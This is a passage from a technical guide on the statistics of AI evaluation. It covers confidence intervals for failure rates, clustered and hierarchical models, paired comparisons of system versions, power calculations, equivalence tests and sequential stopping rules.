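In the example, the centre is 3.78% and the half-width 3.23 points, which gives an interval from 0.55% to 7.0%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* replaces the bell curve with the exact calculation used earlier to bound the failure rate after one or two failures, and uses it for both limits. If two of 100 dialogues fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which a test of 100 dialogues would have a 2.5% chance of two or fewer failures, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of two or more. This method guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate.

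A third method, which is Bayesian, starts with a prior, here one that treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and updates it with the results. After k failures in n dialogues, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its middle 95% is a *credible interval*. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way.

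| Method | 2 failures in 100 | 8 failures in 50 | 0 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.7% to 4.7% | 5.8% to 26.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.55% to 7.0% | 8.3% to 28.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.24% to 7.0% | 7.2% to 29.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta posterior | 0.62% to 7.0% | 8.4% to 28.6% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The last three methods give nearly the same upper limit, so avoiding the first method matters much more than choosing among the other three. The zero-failure bound for 50 dialogues is lower, at 5.8%, because it sets only an upper limit on the rate.

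### How often the intervals contain the true rate

The *coverage* of a method is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and many teams each run 100 dialogues. With the normal approximation, only 87% of the teams get an interval that contains 2%. Nearly all the other teams see no failures, so their intervals have zero width. Coverage is 95% for the Wilson and beta intervals and 98% for Clopper-Pearson.

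Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each of these 80,000 tests, they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how many of the intervals contained the true rate.

In the smaller tests, intervals from the normal approximation and the *bootstrap* contained the true value much less often than their stated confidence level. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the observed results and uses the spread of their averages. If every result is the same, every new sample is too, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. The Wilson and beta intervals had close to the stated coverage at all four test sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

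Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail rate and advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. Arawjo based this advice on new simulations of 15 to 100 items, and some of the simulations used samples of real benchmark results.

The Wilson interval can miss the true failure rate too often when that rate is very low. If the true rate is 0.17%, about 16% of tests with 100 dialogues will include a failure. After one failure, the interval starts at 0.18%, just above the true rate, so only about 84% of tests produce an interval that contains it. These errors make the system look worse than it is, so they are unlikely to lead a company to release something unsafe. A company that needs guaranteed coverage can use the Clopper-Pearson interval.

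### When several runs share a scenario

All the methods so far assume that the dialogues are independent. Suppose testers instead run 20 scenarios ten times each. Eighteen scenarios never fail, one fails eight times and one fails twice, so 10 of the 200 runs fail, a rate of 5%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be sqrt(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.5 percentage points.

That figure is much too small if the testers want to know about other scenarios. Eight of the ten failures came from one scenario, and without it the failure rate would have been 1.1%. A new sample of 20 scenarios could easily contain none like it, or three. The dependence between results from the same scenario is called *clustering*.

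The *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommends for questions that come in related groups, takes the dependence into account:

clustered standard error = sqrt(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the total number of runs, s_ic the result of run i in scenario c (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), and s̄ the overall failure rate. The sums cover all pairs of runs within the same scenario. If runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

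A quicker calculation gives almost exactly the same number. At the average failure rate of 5%, each scenario would have 0.5 failures in ten runs. The worst scenario has 7.5 more than that, the second worst has 1.5 more, and the other 18 each have 0.5 fewer. Squaring these differences and adding them gives 56.25 + 2.25 + 18 × 0.25 = 63. The square root of 63 is about 7.94, and dividing that by the 200 runs gives 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points. Dividing the standard deviation of the 20 failure rates by √20 gives 4.1 points.

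The error is therefore about 2.6 times the naive figure. Since precision depends on the square root of the sample size, the 200 runs give only as much precision as about 30 independent dialogues.

Miller measured the same effect on three public tests, using Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each text, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages.

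| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 texts | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 texts | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions are as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. The ratio for RACE-H is close to 1, so grouping doesn't always matter much, but testers can only find out by calculating the ratio.

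Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent makes the standard error too small, and adding runs makes the problem worse. Milletarì and Kundu show this with simulated data. They gave 20 tasks success probabilities spread between 0 and 1 and ran each task 20 times. The standard error was 7.3 points when they grouped the runs by task and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 runs as independent. As they increased the number of runs to 100 per task, the second figure kept shrinking, although the test still covered only 20 tasks.

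For the 20 scenarios alone, only the within-scenario variance matters, and the standard error is 0.9 points. The naive standard error of 1.5 points is therefore too large for this fixed set and too small for the wider population of scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy across the wider population *generalized accuracy*. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

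### Why clustered errors need many scenarios

Adding and subtracting 1.96 clustered standard errors gives an interval from −2.8% to 12.8% for the 20 scenarios. The lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate, because the clustered formula corrects for dependence within scenarios but still assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve.

Bowyer and colleagues object to Miller's method for this reason. They simulated tests with 2, 6, 20 and 60 groups of five questions, and let the success rate vary from group to group. In the smaller tests, intervals based on clustered standard errors or on a bootstrap that resampled whole groups contained the true rate less often than they should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every size.

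The difference in sample size helps reconcile the two positions. Miller's examples have between 250 and 1,045 groups, while the largest test in the simulation had 60. Bowyer and colleagues also accept that methods based on the normal approximation work for benchmarks with thousands of examples.

The clustered standard error formula fails on a small test because it estimates the spread between scenarios from only the scenarios in the test. Suppose 10% of a company's scenarios always fail and the rest never do. A sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none of the failing ones, and the clustered standard error is then zero, however many times the testers run each scenario.

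When failures are rare, a clustered standard error may be unreliable even with many scenarios. If testers run 1,000 scenarios ten times each and only two scenarios ever fail, those two determine almost the whole estimate of the spread, just as they would with 20 scenarios. Testers should therefore check how many scenarios contain failures, as well as how many they ran, before using a clustered standard error.

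A simple alternative is to count scenarios instead of runs. Two of the 20 scenarios failed at least once, and since the scenarios are independent, we can use the Wilson interval, which is 2.8% to 30%. This range is valid for the share of scenarios that fail at least once in ten runs, but not for the average failure rate.

Wilson intervals adapted to repeated runs also exist. Arawjo's software, evalstats, includes one, but Arawjo has left its validation to future work.

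### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A *hierarchical model* treats each scenario's failure probability as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the scenarios together. Bowyer and colleagues use this version:

p_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

failures in scenario t ~ Binomial(K, p_t)

Here p_t is the failure probability of scenario t, K is the number of runs per scenario, θ is the average failure rate in the population, and d controls how similar the scenarios' failure probabilities are. If d is large, every scenario fails at a rate close to θ. If d is small, most scenarios either almost always fail or almost never do.

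The model needs priors for θ and d. Bowyer and colleagues treat all values of θ as equally plausible and give d an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Their program draws 10,000 pairs of values from these priors and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results. It then resamples the pairs according to their weights and takes the middle 95% of the values of θ.

With the same priors, the credible interval for the 20 scenarios runs from roughly 1% to 18%.

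| Method | 95% interval for 10 failures in 20 × 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, all runs independent | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Wilson, all runs independent | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Normal approximation with clustered error | −2.8% to 12.8% |
| Hierarchical model | About 1% to 18% |

A company that needed a rate below 10% would approve the system based on either of the first two intervals, even though the data are compatible with a rate of almost 20%.

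The model also estimates each scenario separately, through *partial pooling*. For given values of θ and d, the estimate for a scenario with k failures in K runs is

(k + dθ) / (K + d)

With θ = 5% and d = 1, the scenario that failed eight times out of ten gets an estimate of 73%, and one that never failed gets 0.5%. A scenario that failed in its only run would get 52.5% instead of 100%. The estimates move towards the average, and move furthest where there is least data. This movement is called *shrinkage*.

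Longjohn and colleagues take a Bayesian approach without partial pooling. They give each prompt its own beta distribution, then combine the distributions into whatever measure the tester wants, such as the number of prompts with a failure probability above a threshold. Their results apply only to the prompts in the test. The separate priors must also be chosen carefully, because uniform priors for all 20 scenarios in the example would in effect add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each, raising the estimated average failure rate from 5% to 12.5%.

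### Models with more levels

Real tests often have more than two levels. Runs are grouped by scenario, and scenarios by subject, such as refunds or bookings. Testers may also compare several models on all the scenarios. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such data. The method models the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), as a sum of effects for the model, the subject, the task and so on, with partial pooling at each level.

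One of their examples uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI systems that use tools. They tested four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten runs per task. Most tasks were solved in every run or in none, so they used a beta-binomial model similar to the one above, which allows for this pattern. Buran and Čadek also found that a beta-binomial model fitted their data markedly better than a binomial one on both competition mathematics problems and tasks involving software tools.

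*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares HiBayES models with ordinary confidence intervals and with bootstraps that resample single items or whole groups. It uses question-and-answer tests and a benchmark for AI agents. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the group bootstrap's. That is useful when runs are expensive, but shrinkage makes estimates more stable whether or not they are correct. Simulations in which the true rate is known, such as those by Bowyer and colleagues, are better evidence of accuracy.

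Those simulations favoured the Bayesian model in one respect, because the simulated groups varied exactly as the model assumes. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with average success rates that did not match the prior, and the model still came close to the right coverage. But they did not change the distribution of d. The highest fixed success rate they tried was 95%, so the results are weak evidence about systems that fail once in 1,000 dialogues.

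### What the prior costs

Every Bayesian result depends partly on the prior, and in a small test the prior can have a large effect. In the first HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The prior for the spread between subjects had a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The data outweighed this prior because each subject had more than 1,000 questions, but with ten questions each, the prior would have pulled the two estimates close together. In a small safety test, such a prior could make one dangerous type of scenario look much like the others.

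Luettgau and colleagues respond that others can at least criticize a prior that is written down, and recommend simulating results from it before the test to check whether those results are plausible. Testers can also repeat the analysis with a second reasonable prior. If the upper limit moves from 18% to 12%, for example, they need more scenarios before making a firm claim.

The estimate also depends on the structure of the statistical model. The same HiBayES example had 6,768 reasoning questions and 1,257 coding questions, so a simple average over all questions would be about 78%. The hierarchical model estimates an overall success rate of roughly 66%, midway between the two subjects, which Luettgau and colleagues consider more sensible. But neither figure predicts performance in use unless the weight it gives each subject matches that subject's share of real traffic.

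HiBayES also takes extra work to use. It estimates its models by drawing thousands of values in several separate random sequences, and testers have to check that the sequences agree before they trust the result. NIST describes a similar trade-off for *generalized linear mixed models*, which also combine information across questions. In data from 22 language models, these mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions, only some of which testers can check.

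### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on whether scenarios repeat, how many there are, and how many of them contain failures.

| Data | Method |
|---|---|
| Each scenario run once, some failures | Wilson interval, or Clopper-Pearson if coverage must be guaranteed |
| No failures at all | Zero-failure bound, with the number of scenarios as n |
| Repeated runs, and only these scenarios matter | Standard error from the within-scenario variance |
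| Repeated runs of hundreds of scenarios, with failures in many of them | Clustered standard error |
| Repeated runs of few scenarios, or failures in only a few | Hierarchical beta-binomial model, tried with at least two priors |
| Several levels, such as subjects, scenarios and runs | Hierarchical model with a term for each level, weighted by real traffic |

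## Comparing two versions of a system

When a company changes a system's model, instructions or safeguards, it needs to know whether the failure rate has changed. The measured rates for both versions contain random error, so they can differ even if the true rates are equal. Running both versions on the same scenarios removes part of that error.

### Running both versions on the same scenarios

Suppose testers run each version once on 400 scenarios. The old version fails 60 of them (15%) and the new version fails 44 (11%). If each version had its own random set of 400 scenarios, the standard error of the difference would be

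unpaired standard error = sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two failure rates. This gives 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point improvement runs from −0.7 to 8.7 points. The new version could still be slightly worse.

Some of this error arises because one version may happen to get the harder customers. That cannot happen when both versions face the same scenarios, and a *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by calculating the difference within each scenario. The formula given by Miller is

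paired standard error = sqrt(Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

where n is the number of scenarios, d_i is the old version's result on scenario i minus the new version's (with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success), and d̄ is the average of these differences. If testers repeat each scenario, d_i is the difference between the two shares of failed runs.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
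| Old version succeeds | 326 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 30 |

With these results the paired standard error is 1.6 points, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. An unpaired test would need about twice as many dialogues per version for the same precision.

Testing both versions on the same dialogues reduces the number of dialogues needed by an amount that depends on the correlation between their results. If both failure rates have the same standard error, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. High correlations may be rare when each dialogue is run only once. In the chat tasks of *AgentPersonaBench*, two runs of the same model had a kappa of only 0.46, and a changed version is unlikely to agree with the old one more than two runs of the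 old one agree with each other.

Testers should also use the same simulated user, judge and settings for both versions. If they alternate between the versions, a change on the provider's servers will affect both about equally.

### Testing paired pass-or-fail results

The 356 scenarios on which both versions had the same result do not show which is better, so *McNemar's test* uses only the 44 on which they differed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 44 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14, in either direction, would then be 2.3%. This is the *p-value*, and researchers usually call a difference *statistically significant* if the p-value is below 5%.

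The exact calculation is somewhat too cautious in small samples. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives a p-value of 1.6%.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided McNemar test to check only whether the new version is worse. The paper applies the test to more efficient ways of running the model Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. One of these changed 9.0% of the results and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Another changed 8.7% of the results but left accuracy almost the same. Even rerunning the original model changed 1.3%. The number of changed results is therefore poor evidence of a decline unless most of the changes are for the worse.

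Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, because unchanged results add nothing to the test. They ran the original model ten times on a set of 12,032 questions and kept the 6,807 whose results varied. These questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the changes in results caused by two cheaper versions. Dropping the rest saves money when developers test many small modifications. But a safety test should keep some scenarios that the old version always passes, because a new version could start to fail them.

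McNemar's test needs one result per version for each scenario, so testers should not enter ten repeated runs of a scenario as ten independent pairs. They can instead use the paired standard error or a *permutation test*, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for scores other than pass or fail. In a permutation test, a computer randomly swaps the two versions' results within scenarios, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one originally observed.

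### Why a shared random seed does not make two dialogues identical

Testers can also give both versions the same random seed, so that both draw the same random numbers. Suppose the old version has a 70% probability of looking up an order, and the new version has 75%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and looks up the order if the number is below the version's probability. If both versions use the same number, they act differently only when it falls between 0.70 and 0.75, which happens 5% of the time, compared with 40% if each version draws its own number. The average difference is 5 percentage points either way, but sharing the numbers adds much less noise.

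Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested this idea on multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. For two models of different sizes, sharing the random numbers reduced the number of samples needed by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. Their method requires both models to use the same token vocabulary.

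Using the same random numbers for both versions probably helps only briefly in a dialogue, because once the versions choose different tokens, the numbers apply to two different conversations. If the versions chose different tokens at only 1% of steps despite the shared numbers, about 95% of 300-token replies would differ. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model, and small numerical differences can make even two runs of that model diverge. The paired standard error doesn't depend on matching seeds, because it relies only on testing both versions on the same scenarios.

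### How small a difference a test can detect

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. For a paired test, Miller calculates the required number of scenarios as

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where

- n is the number of independent scenarios;
- δ is the true difference in failure rate that the test should detect;
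- α is the accepted chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and z_(α/2) is 1.96 for the usual 5%;
- β is the accepted chance of missing a difference of size δ, so the power is 1 − β, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power;
- ω² is the variance, across scenarios, of the difference between the two versions' true failure probabilities;
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-scenario variances of versions A and B;
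- K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per scenario.

Testers can estimate the three variances from a pilot with repeated runs. If the number of scenarios is fixed, they can rearrange the formula to find the *minimum detectable difference*:

δ = (z_(α/2) + z_β) × sqrt((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

Miller applies this to a test of 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9 and both within-scenario variances equal to 1/6. With one run per question, the sum in the brackets is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.444, and δ is 2.80 × sqrt(0.444/198), or 13.3 points. With ten runs per question, the sum falls to 0.144 and δ to 7.6 points. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 points.

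| Design | Dialogues per version | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 198 scenarios, 1 run each | 198 | 13.3 points |
| 198 scenarios, 10 runs each | 1,980 | 7.6 points |
| 198 scenarios, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 6.6 points |
| 1,980 scenarios, 1 run each | 1,980 | 4.2 points |

Ten runs already come close to the limit of what repeats can achieve.

Miller's example mistakenly derives ω² = 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. That correlation gives ω² = 1/12, while 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. With ω² = 1/12, the minimum detectable differences would be 12.9 and 6.8 points.

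Repeats help more when the same scenarios are difficult for both versions, because ω² is then small. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison of two typical models needs an observed difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold.

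### How many full runs each version needs

Some teams run a fixed set of tasks several times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many full runs they need from σ, the standard deviation of the overall score between runs. In their coding tests, σ was typically 1.5 points.

The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ × sqrt(2/n). For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times this standard error. Solving for n gives

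n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

To detect a 2-point change, each version needs 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8 runs, which rounds up to 9. A 1-point change takes 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 1)² = 35.3, which rounds up to 36. The test has 500 tasks, so each version needs 4,500 or 18,000 attempts, respectively.

This calculation accounts for variation between runs on those 500 tasks, but not for the choice of tasks. In an example from Wang, one model always answers the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another always answers 52 correctly. The results never vary between runs, so σ is zero and a single run seems to be enough. But on another 100 questions, the first model could easily score higher.

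The choice of tasks can matter more than the variation between runs. If ω² were 1/9, as in Miller's example, a test with 500 tasks could not reliably detect a difference below 4.2 points in the wider population of tasks, however many times each task was run. For a minor change to the instructions, ω² could be much smaller.

### Comparing versions that rarely fail

A safeguard that halves a failure rate of 1% improves it by only half a percentage point, so testers need many dialogues to detect the change. With independent samples for the two versions, the number of dialogues per version is

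n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²

where p_A and p_B are the two failure rates. The table uses 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| Fall in failure rate | Dialogues per version | Expected failures, old version | Expected failures, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | About 430 | 43 | 22 |
| 1% to 0.5% | About 4,700 | 47 | 23 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | About 47,000 | 47 | 24 |
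| 0.01% to 0.005% | About 471,000 | 47 | 24 |

To detect a halving of the failure rate, testers need to see about 70 failures across both versions, however rare the failures are. Larger improvements are easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.1% takes only about 1,100 dialogues per version.

Pairing, or testing both versions on the same scenarios, helps if a version fails the same scenarios on every run. If the new version fixes half of the old version's failures and introduces none, about 1,600 shared scenarios are enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If failures occur at random across scenarios, pairing barely reduces the number of scenarios needed.

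### Testing many categories of failure

A company may want to compare many kinds of failure separately, such as wrong refunds, rude replies and privacy breaches. If it tests 20 independent categories at a 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Checking the data repeatedly during a test also raises the chance of a false alarm.

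The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at a 5% level each of the 20 categories needs a p-value below 0.25%. *Holm's method* gives the same protection but can detect more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 20, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With four categories and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30, the first two are significant under Bonferroni and the first three under Holm.

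Both methods make real changes harder to detect. At a significance level of 0.25%, a test needs about 90% more dialogues to keep its power at 80%. Testers can avoid this for their most important question by naming one primary test in advance. *FutureBench* (2026), which measures how often models adopt false answers, names a single McNemar comparison in advance and labels its other, uncorrected comparisons exploratory.

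Testers who only want to know whether anything has got worse can combine the categories. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of doing so:

- The *pooled test* adds up the changed results from all categories and works best when many have got worse.
- The *max-drop test* looks at the largest decline relative to its standard error and works best when only one category has got worse.
- *Fisher's method* combines the p-values of the separate categories and falls between the other two.

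They suggest investigating whenever any of the three is significant, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 15%. That risk may be worth taking for severe failures, because a false alarm only requires a further test on new scenarios, while a missed problem reaches customers.

### Why the best-scoring version looks better than it is

Developers often test several versions and keep the one with the lowest measured failure rate. That rate is probably low partly by luck, so on average it is below the version's true failure rate. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

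Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size when the test scenarios are new and both the errors and the true differences follow a bell curve:

average overstatement = κ × e² / sqrt(s² + e²)

Here e is the part of each version's standard error not shared with the others, and s is the standard deviation of the versions' true failure rates. The factor κ is the expected maximum of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one per version. It is 1.03 for 4 versions and 1.77 for 16.

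Suppose 16 versions all have a true failure rate of 16%, and testers run each on the same 100 scenarios. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3.7 points. If the versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, the part of the error that differs between versions has a standard deviation of 3.7 × √0.5 = 2.6 points. The lowest of 16 such errors is on average about 1.77 standard deviations below zero, so the version with the lowest measured rate looks 1.77 × 2.6 = 4.6 points better than it is. A company that chose it would expect a failure rate of about 11% and get 16%.

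Reusing the same scenarios through repeated rounds of changes can make the problem worse. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Another test used GEPA, a program that improves instructions automatically. GEPA started from instructions that were already good and used 16 questions for selection. The reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

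The remedy is to test the chosen version and the original on scenarios not used in the selection. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 new questions removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. Requiring a significant McNemar test before accepting each change worked less well because it also rejected useful changes, which lost 7 to 12 points of improvement on one task.

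### When no significant change means no change

Suppose the old version fails 10 of 100 scenarios and the new version fails 13. Nine scenarios fail only with the new version and six only with the old. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.61, so the change is far from significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from −3.4 to 9.4 percentage points, so the failure rate could have almost doubled.

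*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the study was too small or too variable to detect one. To tell these apart, testers can use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant, and check whether the data rule out anything larger. With the usual method, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), they accept equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

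Testers need to choose the margin before they see the results. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect that would matter. In the example, a margin of 10 points would make the two versions "equivalent", but a company that chose it after seeing the interval would only be describing its data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins "exclusion bounds" because they show which effects the data rule out, not that the remaining effects are unimportant.

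Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many items an equivalence test needs when the true difference is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / m²

where D is the share of items on which the versions' results differ and m is the margin. For compressed models, which store their numbers with fewer digits to run more cheaply, the median D was 12%. A margin of 2 points then takes 1,855 items.

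This calculation gives only about 60% power, not the 80% Singh describes, because the interval has to stay inside the margin on both sides. Reaching 80% power requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the number of scenarios to about 2,570. If a quarter of the results differ, as in many repeated dialogues, the test needs about 5,350 scenarios for a margin of 2 points and 21,400 for a margin of 1 point.

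Few published comparisons are large enough to be conclusive. Singh analysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had made little or no difference, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

Two versions can be equally accurate on average and still behave differently. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found similar changes between successive versions of two models, using 2,000 questions with ten answers to each. One upgrade raised the average score by only 1.6 points, but among the questions that were not almost always right or almost always wrong, 34% got reliably better and 28%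 got reliably worse. Comparing a single answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

When failures are rare, the margin must also be small, because a margin of 2 percentage points would allow a failure rate of 0.1% to rise to 2.1%. Companies usually need to rule out only an increase, so they can use a one-sided test, for which Singh's formula does give 80% power. If both versions fail independently in 0.1% of dialogues, ruling out a rise to 0.15% takes about 49,000 dialogues per version.

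## Deciding when to stop and reporting every run

Tests with tens of thousands of dialogues are expensive, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer seems clear. They are also tempted to rerun a dialogue when its result looks wrong. Either practice can make a system look better than it is, unless testers set the rules for stopping and rerunning before they see any results.

### Retrying until a dialogue passes

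Suppose the system fails a scenario 20% of the time, and testers allow three attempts and record a pass if any of them succeeds. All three attempts fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the testers report this pass@3 result as the success rate, 100 such scenarios would show about one failure instead of 20.

Counting every attempt still overstates the failure rate if testers retry each scenario until it passes, because difficult scenarios get more attempts. Suppose half the scenarios never fail and the other half fail 50% of the time, so the average failure rate is 25%. An easy scenario takes one run, and a difficult one takes two on average, one of which fails, so a third of all runs are failures. The first attempt at each scenario gives an unbiased estimate, and testers can use later attempts to investigate what went wrong.

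A test should include automatic retries if customers get them too. For example, if a shop's software restarts a failed refund, the testers should let it do so and judge the outcome the customer sees.

### Checking the results too often

Suppose testers compare two versions after every 100 dialogues and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. Even if the versions are equally good, each look at the data is another chance to find a difference by luck. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten such looks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look brings the overall rate back to 5%. McPherson advised researchers to state the number and timing of the looks in the study plan.

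More looks at the data make a false alarm more likely. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies comparing two identical groups, with 100 looks per study, and 37.6% of the studies reported a difference. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is certain if the looks never end.

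### Wald's sequential test

Some tests allow a look after every dialogue. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced one that compares two failure rates and stops when the results clearly favour one of them. Suppose the two rates are 0.1% and 1%, and the testers accept a 5% chance of error in each direction. After each dialogue they update the likelihood ratio, here with the lower rate on top:

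ratio = (0.999 / 0.99)^(clean dialogues) × (0.001 / 0.01)^(failures)

They choose the lower rate if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the higher rate if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise they run another dialogue.

Each clean dialogue multiplies the ratio by 1.0091, so 326 clean dialogues in a row bring it to 19. A failure divides the ratio by 10, and making up for that takes about 254 more clean dialogues.

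| Failures so far | Clean dialogues needed to choose 0.1% | Choose 1% if clean dialogues number at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | Not possible |
| 1 | 580 | Not possible |
| 2 | 835 | 183 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 |

The test takes about 410 dialogues on average if the true failure rate is 0.1%, and about 240 if it is 1%. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 628 dialogues and allows up to two failures. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average at either of these failure rates.

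A run of 326 clean dialogues is much more likely at a failure rate of 0.1% than at 1%, but it does not prove that the rate is 0.1% or lower. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has a 38% chance of completing 326 dialogues without a failure, and the zero-failure bound for 326 dialogues is 0.9%. A company whose limit is 0.1% should therefore use that as the higher of the two rates. If the lower rate is 0.01%, it needs 3,270 clean dialogues.

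The probability that the lower rate is correct depends on how likely each rate seemed before the test, as well as on the ratio of 19. Someone who gave the higher rate a 90% chance before the test should still give it a 32% chance afterwards. The calculation also assumes independent dialogues, so 326 runs of a few scenarios would not be enough.

### A bet against a failure rate

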